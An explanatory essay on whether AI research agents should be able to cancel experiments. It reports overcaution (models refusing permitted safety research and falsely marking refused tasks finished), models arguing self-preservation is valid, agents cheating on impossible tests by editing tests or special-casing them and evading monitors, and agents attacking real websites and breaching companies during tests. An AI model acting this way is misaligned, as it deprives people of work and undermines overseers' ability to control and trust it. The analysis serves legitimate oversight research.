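# Should automated research agents be able to cancel their own experiments?

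## What it means for a research agent to cancel an experiment

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them with tools or instruments, and interprets the results. Nearly all recent ones build on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which engineers connect to other software so that it can write and run code, start jobs on a computing cluster, and read the output. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it selects the next action itself within at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot when a person directs every step.

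Automated research agents are older than language models. About twenty years ago, a "robot scientist" automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics. According to Ding and colleagues, its successor, Adam, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Today's systems work on a much wider range of problems, and some attempt every step from choosing a problem to writing the manuscript.

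Canceling an experiment means calling it off, before or after it has started, whether the reason is good or bad. Scientists do this often, sometimes because the design cannot answer the question, the money has run out, or the early results are disappointing and they don't want to see the rest. When an agent plans and runs experiments, someone has to decide whether it may also cancel them, and whether its decision stands when a person disagrees.

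### One experiment, from hypothesis to report

In an ordinary experiment, an agent might test the hypothesis that a small language model learns facts better from training text without duplicate documents. It plans six training runs, three on the full text and three on the text without duplicates. The runs in each group differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the order of the documents. Each model goes through its text once. Each run takes 20 hours on eight processors, so the experiment uses 960 processor-hours. The agent then quizzes the six models, compares their scores and writes a report.

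OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, divides research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI took these phases from a taxonomy by the research organisation Epoch AI. An agent could cancel an experiment in any phase.

While the agent is still deciding whether to test a hypothesis, it weighs the hypothesis against other uses of the computers, and it loses only an idea if it cancels. In the design phase, the agent may find a flaw before writing any code. For example, removing duplicates shortens the text, so one pass through it also means less training, and a lower score could come from either the removal or the reduced training. The agent can then cancel the experiment or repair the design by giving every model the same number of training steps, and repair is often better. In the build phase,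 the agent writes the code and can try it on a small sample, which may show that the text has too few duplicates to test the hypothesis. At about this point, some existing systems have a pre-run check that a design must pass before it may run.

Once the runs start, the experiment uses more computing time every hour. If one run from each group has finished and the two scores match, the agent might stop the other four and save 640 processor-hours. During the analysis there is hardly any computing time left to save, but the agent can still abandon the experiment after a first look at the scores. It can also leave the experiment out of the report.

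Cancelling later saves fewer hours and discards more data. Cancelling at the design stage saves all 960 hours and loses no data, while discarding six finished scores saves almost no time.

### Five acts that look alike

"The agent cancelled the experiment" can describe several quite different events.

| Act | What the agent does | What becomes of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to take part | It stays open, and a person or another agent can run it |
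| Veto | Calls it off before it starts | Nobody runs it, once the veto takes effect |
| Hold | Pauses and waits for a person to decide | It runs or not, as the person decides |
| Stopping mid-run | Ends it after it has started | Partial data remain |
| Silent abandonment | Drops it and does not record that it was planned, or why it was dropped | It vanishes, and nobody knows what to ask about |

The most important distinction is between refusal and veto. An agent that refuses to run the duplicates experiment is only declining to do the work itself. A researcher can give the same design to another agent that afternoon, so a mistaken refusal only causes a delay. A veto stops everyone else from running the experiment too, so if it is mistaken, the result is lost. An argument for letting agents decline work they object to is therefore not enough on its own to support letting them forbid others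 from doing it.

In practice, an agent's refusal can work much like a veto if every available agent runs on the same model and no person has time to run the experiment by hand, because a refusal by one agent makes refusals by the others likely. Similarly, putting an experiment on hold until a person responds effectively cancels it if no one ever does.

Stopping mid-run attracts less notice because it looks like routine maintenance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classes overseeing a training run as engineering, along with writing the code and setting up the infrastructure, and treats research as a separate category. But ending four runs early because two scores matched is a research decision, since it rests on a judgment about what the missing scores would have shown. Agents are already well placed to make that decision. OpenAI reports that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs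 increased notably between January and August 2026.

Silent abandonment differs from the other acts in what the agent records, not in when it acts. Vetoing a design and logging the reasons does not count, but an agent that tries twelve designs and reports only the one that worked has silently abandoned the other eleven, even if it had a decent reason for dropping each. Ding and colleagues list picking a result afterwards from many attempts as one way a machine-written paper can mislead, and their count suggests that outsiders would often struggle to notice. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, and a missing trace does not prove that anything was dropped, but it does prevent readers from checking. The older robot scientists kept better records, since they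 logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form.

### Who has the last word

Three positions on the agent's authority are possible, and they differ in who has the last word.

An agent with a binding veto makes the final decision to cancel an experiment. The cancellation takes effect without anyone else's approval, and a person who disagrees can complain but cannot overrule it. If the agent can only object or put the experiment on hold, a person makes the final decision. The experiment goes ahead in the meantime if the agent objects, but waits for the person's decision if the agent puts it on hold.

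A person makes the decision whether the agent objects or holds, but the two rules have different results when nobody is there to read the agent's message. Suppose the agent detects the flaw in the duplicates experiment at two in the morning, with all six runs ready to start at once. If it may only object, the runs begin, and they have used 288 processor-hours by the time a researcher opens the message at eight. If it may hold, the researcher finds a question from the agent and an experiment that has not started. If its veto is binding, the researcher finds that the agent has cancelled the experiment and explained why, and the processors have probably been used for something else overnight.

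A laboratory could set different rules for different cases. It could make the agent's veto binding for experiments that cost little and require a hold for expensive ones, or let agents stop runs that have crashed but not runs whose results look dull. For larger choices, the stated practice is that people make the final decision. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities and "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

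### The missing result

All three positions run into the same difficulty. An experiment that never runs yields no result, so nothing shows whether cancelling it was right.

Suppose the agent vetoes the duplicates experiment because the models trained without duplicates get less training than the others. If the experiment had run, those models might still have scored higher. More training normally helps, so the flaw could not have explained the gain, and the result would have been useful. If they had scored lower, nobody could have told whether the cause was the shorter training or the missing duplicates. The same veto, made for the same reason, would be a mistake in the first case and would avoid an uninformative experiment in the second. Because the experiment never ran, there are no scores to show which case applies.

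A decision to cancel an experiment can be sound even if it turns out badly, just as a bet at good odds can lose. But checking whether the agent judges the odds well requires outcomes, and vetoed experiments have none. Suppose an agent reviews 100 designs, vetoes 30 and runs 70, of which 50 turn out useful. About 71% of the experiments it ran were useful, but nobody knows how many of the 30 it vetoed would have been. Each one that would have been useful is a false veto, so the agent may have lost anywhere from none of the useful experiments to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If it also abandoned designs without recording them, even that upper limit is too low. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

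The computing time freed by cancelling an experiment usually goes to other work, whose results can be examined. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of processors working on models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed processors. To judge a cancellation fairly, one would have to compare the value of the replacement work with that of the cancelled experiment, but only the replacement work has produced a result.

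Another model's opinion can't replace the missing result, because it is also a prediction that someone has to test, however skilled the model is. Ding and colleagues also cite an early warning from the 2023 work on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, which found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it graded its own work. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence about current models' skill.

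The three positions differ in how much people can learn about whether the agent's objections are right. If the agent only objects, or places a hold that a person lifts, the experiment runs and the result tests the objection. These results give some evidence, but the sample is skewed because people will tend to overrule the agent where its reasons look weakest. A binding veto produces no such evidence unless someone deliberately runs a share of the vetoed designs, which spends some of the money the vetoes saved. Stopping an experiment mid-run falls in between, because the partial data may hint at where it was heading.

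### How much research agents already do

The leading AI laboratories now use agents so widely that who should have the authority to cancel experiments is a practical question. The fullest figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports from it that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth step on Epoch AI's scale from zero to five. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes it as the level at which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that step or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None had reached the top step, full autonomy.

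About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards, and people see about 50 of its most serious cases a week. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor designs, so a blocked action is different from a cancelled experiment. But if each of those agents put one experiment on hold a week, people would have 30,000 questions to answer each week, compared with the 50 or so cases they see now.

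OpenAI uses a different measure, the ratio of agent running time to human labour. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, while before June the ratio had been below one. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although available computing power grew considerably over the same period. The agents still need steering. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced, but this is limited reassurance because an agent needs only a line or two to drop an experiment. OpenAI does not report how many experiments its agents dropped.

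The companies reported all these figures themselves and have an interest in how fast they appear to move, and OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary. The one partial outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, but saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

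Redactions limit the check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to verify.

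OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. At present, a person who assigns a task will ask what became of it, but nobody is waiting for the answer to a question that an agent set for itself.

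## The case for letting agents cancel their own experiments

Three arguments support giving an agent a binding veto. Agents propose more experiments than anyone can run, so something has to discard designs as fast as agents produce them. An agent that isn't allowed to give up on a hopeless task may cheat or do things nobody authorised. And an agent that sees an experiment causing harm shouldn't have to wait for permission to stop it. These are good reasons to let agents stop experiments, but a binding veto needs further justification because it also prevents people from reversing the agent's decision.

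### More designs than anyone can run

Agents have made it easier to produce ideas but not to test them. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, testing is now the bottleneck in science, and in most fields the gap between proposing and testing ideas is widening. The problem is smaller in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Automated laboratories may help in other fields, but they are expensive, suit only some kinds of research, and don't make cells grow faster.

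José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's unpublished answer. At that pace, one agent would propose more than 900 explanations a year, while the team took years to establish one.

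Suppose 100 agents each propose ten designs a day, and the equipment can run 20. Somebody or something has to drop the other 980. At five minutes per design, reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours, or a full day's work for ten or eleven reviewers. If the agents first cut the number to 40, one person could read them all in under three and a half hours.

Some agents already discard candidates on this scale. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better algorithms by generating many versions, keeping those that score highest and building the next generation from them. It runs unattended, so nobody approves each rejection. But AlphaEvolve measures how well a candidate performs before dropping it, while an agent that vetoes an experiment has only a prediction of the result. When the candidates are materials rather than programs, even AlphaEvolve's highest scorers are unconfirmed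 until someone makes and measures them.

There is a little evidence that agents choose well when they have to predict results. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates, and an agent called Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. The comparison covers only five drugs, and the company that makes Co-Scientist reported it as a positive example. It also includes only drugs that Peltz or the agent chose to test, so it doesn't show whether an agent would be right to cancel a test.

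Google DeepMind also warns that agents tuned for caution can drift towards safe, known ideas. One cautious reviewer on a committee of ten does limited damage, but if all 100 agents run on the same cautious model, they may drop the same kind of unusual design every day.

Even if the agents choose well, the volume of designs is a reason to have them sort, which they can do without making the final decision. An agent can rank 980 designs below the cutoff and leave them in a list. The equipment stays just as busy, the reviewer still reads only 40 designs, and a researcher who disagrees with the ranking can pull number 412 forward. A defender of the binding veto could reply that nobody will ever reach number 412, so the ranking amounts to a veto anyway. That is probably true for most designs. But letting people overrule the ranking takes almost no effort when they don't use the option, and it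 lets them rescue the occasional design that the agents undervalued.

### When an agent has no way out

An agent that can't cancel an experiment might cheat, that is, get the task scored as a success in a way its instructions forbid. Suppose the agent in the duplicates experiment finds that its training text contains hardly any duplicates. If allowed, it could cancel and report that the experiment won't work, but if it had to deliver a result, it might change the quiz until one group scored higher.

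In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this kind of situation with programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. They started from two established collections, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming problems) and SWE-bench (faults in real software projects). Each task comes with a written description of what the code should do and a set of tests, small programs that check whether it does.

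They then made the tests contradict the description in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct answer for one range is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added another that required a different answer for the same input. Code that follows the description fails in both versions, so any pass is cheating.

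Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran each altered test against the project's real fix and against an empty fix, and discarded the task if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set had 103 tasks in each version. The researchers did not run this check on it because it has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed not to change them. They could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failures after each attempt. Under these conditions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve much less code, it cheated on only 2.9%.

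Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second one. In one task where a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 redefined equality so that the value counted as equal to any string.

#### What the exit changed

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the simpler tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when told only to follow the description and pass all the tests without modifying them. When told to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, it cheated on 1%. The same stricter wording reduced the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from above 85% to 33%. Stricter wording helped less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to the 54% already given.

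The agents that cheated on 54% of tasks already had instructions to stop, but they had no way to do it. The software around them required a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission it sent back the failures and let them try again.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in a task end their run immediately by submitting a set phrase, which flagged the task for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of these tasks without it.

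The exit may have reduced cheating by giving agents an honest way to finish, which is the explanation that favours the argument. But it also cut runs short, and an agent whose run has ended can't cheat on its next attempt. The instruction to look for errors may also have reminded agents that the task itself could be wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. That may not matter to a laboratory that only wants less cheating, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether being trapped causes agents to cheat.

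Other results in the paper suggest that cheating depends on how easy a shortcut is, as well as on whether the agent is stuck. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, as one would expect if failure pushes agents towards shortcuts. But agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a large, difficult project an agent may need to understand a lot of code before even a shortcut works.

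A laboratory can also reduce cheating by removing the opportunity. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents did worse on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them kept the ordinary scores up. It worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and for that model it worked better than offering a way out of the task.

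An agent may use the exit on a task it could have solved. Zhong and colleagues call the loss on the original, solvable tasks "relatively small", but how much it matters depends on how rare impossible tasks are. If five of 100 tasks are impossible, cutting the cheating rate on them from 54% to 9% prevents about two cheated results. If the exit also lowered the success rate on the other 95 by three percentage points, a figure chosen only for this example, it would prevent about three honest ones. The exit could still be worthwhile, because a cheated result may mislead everyone who builds on it, while an unsolved task can go to someone else.

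Catching cheating afterwards is a weak substitute for letting agents cancel. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models monitor for cheating by reading the records of runs where it had occurred. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had claimed that code contradicting the description was there for "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation.

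All of these figures describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. The figures also come from programming tasks with planted contradictions, and flaws in experiments are rarely as obvious as a test that requires one number to equal both 2 and 3.

#### A way out or a final say

*ImpossibleBench* let the agent stop work and flag the task for a person, who could then have repaired the test and handed the task back, given it to another agent, or dropped it. In the terms used for research agents, this is closest to a hold. The agent could not close a task against the wishes of the person who set it. The fall from 54% to 9% is therefore evidence for giving agents a permitted way out, but it does not show whether their decision should be final.

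A supporter of the binding veto can answer that flagging an impossible task doesn't help if people routinely send it back with a note to try harder. That is a fair worry, and the experiment didn't test it, because each run ended when the agent flagged the task. But an agent that gets the same impossible task back can flag it again. It needs a final say only if someone keeps insisting, and a rule against insisting would address that more directly than a general power to cancel experiments. Zhong and colleagues also only permitted agents to stop. Rewarding them for stopping would be a different intervention, with its own risks.

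### Two incidents from 2026

Impossible tasks also turn up by accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, which took part in the outside investigation, found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

In October 2026 a safety company called Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a benchmark by Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 of the agents then acted without authorisation against Epoch AI's real website.

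Press accounts come from TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, and from IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, a Chinese report that draws on Trajectory Labs' blog post. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to TecnoAndroid, Epoch AI has not independently verified which models were involved. Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break in anywhere. It has also admitted that it began the tests without Epoch AI's consent and relied on the model's built-in safeguards without enough monitoring of its own. It suspended all its tests of this kind on 2 November.

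The incident fits the argument, but besides lacking an exit, these agents were explicitly and repeatedly ordered to keep going, which is a stronger push than a fixed number of turns. It shows what can happen under an order never to stop. The reports describe no comparison group that had the same task and permission to give up, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour an exit would have prevented.

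Google has described a case in which a Gemini model did stop. In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI systems for security risks, was running a test in which the model had to gain access to computer systems. A fault in the test environment gave the model internet access, and it got into the systems of three real companies. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped" (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*; AFP in Khaleej Times, *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords*, 2026).

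The quote doesn't include the reason the model stopped. TechRadar says, in its own paraphrase, that the model stopped once it had worked out that the systems were outside the test. This is plausible, but it comes second-hand from a company with an interest in its model looking restrained. The model also stopped only after it had gained access to protected systems in all three cases, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, which follows the Wall Street Journal's original report.

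Irregular's spokesperson attributed the case to an issue that the company had already reported involving other laboratories' models. *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one evaluation for which Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. Such a mistake is easy to make and hard for an agent to notice, since everything in the task suggests that the target is fictional.

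The two incidents suggest, but do not establish, that a model's willingness to stop depends partly on what people have told it. The tasks, the instructions and possibly the model versions differed, and in each case the main account comes from a company explaining its own incident. Still, telling agents never to give up is risky, whatever a laboratory decides about vetoes.

### Stopping before harm is done

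The May incident also supports the argument from harm. Khaleej Times reports that Google discovered the events in July, about two months later. A model that needed a person's agreement to stop would have had to continue in the meantime, because no one at Google knew about the events.

It can make sense for an agent to cancel an experiment even when the problem it suspects is unlikely. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its experiment will overwrite a colleague's data, which took 500 hours to collect. Stopping and restarting would waste five hours, while the expected loss from carrying on is 50 hours. The agent should therefore stop, even though nine out of ten such alarms will be false. Asking first doesn't help if the data will be gone before anyone answers.

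The case for letting an agent stop an experiment immediately, without asking, is very strong for most computer experiments, because interrupting a run wastes little besides time. The case is weaker when stopping itself does damage. Some measurements can't be repeated, and some procedures are more dangerous to halt halfway than to finish.

The example supports an immediate stop, but that stop could be temporary. The agent needs to act within minutes, while the decision about whether to run the experiment again can wait until the colleague has checked the data. An objection alone would come too late, but a hold would protect the data just as well as a binding veto. The two differ only the next morning, when the colleague finds a backup copy and wants to restart the job. She can do that under a hold, but under a binding veto she has to persuade the agent first.

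Stopping alone is also not enough. If an agent gets into someone else's system and quietly stops, it prevents further damage but leaves the owner unaware of what happened. The three companies in the May case needed to know, and according to TechRadar, Irregular informed Google in late July. An agent with the power to stop should also have a duty to report to someone who will read the report.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic allows Claude to decline work it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but asks it to do so openly rather than quietly do the job badly. The company also wants Claude's objections to be aimed at staying out of the work, not at steering what other people do.

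Under those principles, an agent that objects to an experiment may refuse to take part and explain why. An agent that used its objection to stop anyone from running the experiment would be steering the outcome. The document therefore gives good support for open refusal and reporting, but weighs against a binding veto. It also describes what Anthropic wants, which doesn't guarantee how a model will act. Many of the agents in *ImpossibleBench* edited the tests despite clear instructions not to.

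The remaining argument for a binding veto is that the person overseeing the agent may be the problem. An agent might halt a dangerous experiment, and a manager with a deadline might order it to resume. If the manager can overrule the agent, the halt only delays the experiment by a few hours. A binding veto would do some good here that a hold or a refusal might not, because the manager can lift a hold and can respond to a refusal by giving the work to a more compliant agent.

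This is the best reason for giving an agent the last word, but it relies heavily on the agent's judgement. The agent has to be right about the harm in precisely those cases where a person who has heard its reasons still disagrees. The May incident gives reason to doubt that it would be. According to Google, Gemini mistook three real companies for part of a test, and acted on that mistake until it was inside their systems. An agent that can make that mistake can presumably also make the opposite one, and permanently forbid a harmless experiment because it looks dangerous.

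## The case for leaving the decision with people

Under the opposite rule, an agent may object to an experiment or decline to work on it, but only a person can cancel it. The main argument for this rule is that whoever decides which experiments run also decides what anyone can learn, and that this is too much control to give an agent whose interests and values are hard to check. Someone can accept this argument and still think that agents judge experiments well.

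### Who decides what can be learned

Suppose an agent manages the experiments for a company choosing among three filters for its training data. The agent runs twelve comparisons of filters A and B, cancels all six experiments involving filter C because they look unpromising, and reports that A works better than B. Everything in the report is true, but the company adopts A and forgets about C without having any results against it. The agent appeared to be saving computing time, but it also ruled out one of the company's three options.

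Inventing a bad score for C would have been easier to catch, because somebody could have repeated the experiment and found a different score. A cancelled experiment leaves no score to dispute, and a company with no results on C has little reason to look into it.

Cancelling even a few experiments can leave a serious flaw undetected. If only one of ten tests of a new model would reveal the flaw, and an agent cancels three of them for unrelated reasons, there is a 30% chance that it cancels the one that matters. The chance is higher if that test involves something agents tend to object to, such as deceiving the model under test.

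Research directors and funding bodies already have this kind of power, but their colleagues can question them, appeal over their heads or take an idea elsewhere. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss automating alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They suggest that at a later stage of automation, agents would propose and carry out most of this research, while people, much like funders, would evaluate the outputs, set the broad direction and allocate resources. Giving the agents a binding veto would reduce people's control over resources. People would still pay for the research and read the reports, but they couldn't insist on a study that the agents had ruled out.

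An agent that can veto any proposed experiment can steer the research, even though, as defenders of the veto can rightly point out, it can't force anyone to run one. If a company is choosing among experiments A, B and C and the agent blocks C, the company will choose A or B.

### When cancelling is the risky choice

Cancelling an experiment prevents it from breaking anything, but whether that is cautious depends on what happens without the result. If a company releases a model only after it passes a test, cancelling the test delays the release. But if a million people already use the model, they keep using it, and nobody finds out whether it has the fault the test was meant to detect.

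Suppose such a test takes 500 processor-hours and has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would harm 1,000 of a product's million users. An agent that prioritizes saving computing time will focus on the 98% chance of finding nothing. But running the test and fixing what it finds would spare 20 people on average. Whoever is responsible for the product should decide whether that is worth 500 processor-hours.

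Anthropic describes a related case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model. A user asked for software that would rewrite test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. This would make the results more reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Opus 4.6 refused, partly on the grounds that disguising the tests would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic calls this justification confusing, because the purpose was to improve the evaluations.

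Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it had classed the request as harmful, and no sign that its stated reason was a pretext. So the model was probably sincere but wrong. If the model had held a binding veto, Anthropic would have been left with tests that its models could recognise.

Mistakes like this are harder to correct in safety research than in most sciences. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to abandon the idea. They could correct the error because people kept running experiments, including ones whose answers seemed obvious. In alignment research, a company that is too optimistic may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

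This argument doesn't cover every experiment. Nobody is in danger if an agent cancels a comparison of two training texts, so a laboratory could accept the argument and still make vetoes binding for routine work. It would need a person to decide what counts as routine, since an agent could wrongly classify a safety test as routine.

### Whether agents have a stake in the answer

Organisations try to keep people out of decisions in which they have a personal stake. For example, a company's managers don't decide whether auditors may look at its accounts. A research agent could have a similar conflict of interest when an experiment concerns its own training, its replacement, or work by another copy of the same model.

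There is some evidence that models favour models from their own family. Anthropic asked several Claude models to score how safely an agent had behaved, from 0 to 10, and told them that the agent was either Claude or another company's model. All the transcripts came from a model outside the test, so any difference in scores reflected the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores when told that the agent was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points. This is a small bias in some models, and the test measured grading rather than decisions to cancel experiments.

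The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied more directly how models treat research that would change models like themselves. The results are weak evidence that agents protect their own interests, and stronger evidence that their values can differ from those of the people they work for.

#### The first study

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 Preview, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the users and wrote the software tools' output.

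The scenarios differed in aim, in method, in whether the research was about the assistant or another model, and in whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Some aims concerned safety, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, reducing false reports of wrongdoing to the authorities, or changing a model's values. Others were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. The methods included writing training data, summarising the results of training runs and choosing monitors for a model's traffic.

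Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a selection of the flagged runs judged them all false alarms. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused a lot of the work, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less on every type of task.

| Type of task | Which model the research is about | How often Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused |
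|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The assistant itself | Frequently |
| Safety research | Another model | About as often |
| General research | The assistant itself | Much less often |
| General research, neutral wording | The assistant itself | Slightly more than with the original wording for Opus 4.5 Preview, less for Sonnet 4.5 |
| General research, neutral wording | Another model | About as often as when the research was about the assistant |

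Souly and colleagues added the neutral wording because the model simulating the users sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do pupils' homework.

Overall, the two models did not refuse more often when the research was about themselves, which suggests that self-interest did not drive the refusals. The comparison is imperfect because, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant could also see another model as its replacement. Still, the aim of the research mattered much more than whose behaviour it would change.

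The two models sometimes refused because they objected to the direction of the research, often arguing that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. Sometimes they considered a task too broad because it would directly change models in use or their training data. They also said that an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval and oversight.

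Acting on the objections to scope and self-training would give people more control, so they hardly suggest an agent trying to take over the research. The objection to direction is more troubling. If the model's veto were binding, a company that wanted to make its models less inclined to preserve themselves could be blocked by a model that thinks self-preservation is worth keeping.

These were simulations, and the models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 Preview did so in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 17.1% when it reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. According to Anthropic, the released version of Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less than the preview.

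But Souly and colleagues also ran into refusals twice in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format the study's scenario descriptions because it objected to assisting with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. On another occasion, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a page explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the explanation.

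#### What a person could still do

The researcher with the transcripts lost some time writing an explanation, and could also have edited the text by hand or tried another model. The results suggest that another model would often have worked, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 rarely refused. A binding veto would have ended the project at Sonnet 4.5's first answer.

An immediate, binding veto could turn a passing doubt into a permanent decision. Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly less often when it reasoned before answering, and it sometimes considered refusing before deciding that it was overthinking the task. When the assistants worked alone, the software sent them a reminder whenever they stopped without marking the task as finished. After two or three reminders, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 occasionally reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started work. Repeated reminders are a form of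 pressure, so these reversals don't prove that the first answer was wrong.

Refusals were less open when the assistants worked alone. Both models often marked a task as finished without attempting it. This was the only way to end the run, so it may not have been an attempt to deceive anyone. But a manager who looked only at the list of finished tasks would have thought the research was done. A laboratory that relies on people to reassign refused work therefore needs to give agents a separate way to report that they have declined it.

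#### What changed in the second study

By April 2026, refusal rates were close to zero for the two newest models in a study by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The study tested pre-release versions of those models, Opus 4.7 Preview and Mythos Preview, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The scenarios again placed each model inside an AI company, but the models now had to complete every task without human help. According to UK AISI's post on the study, the 297 scenarios varied the aim of the research, its method and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. Kirk and colleagues again found no unprompted sabotage.

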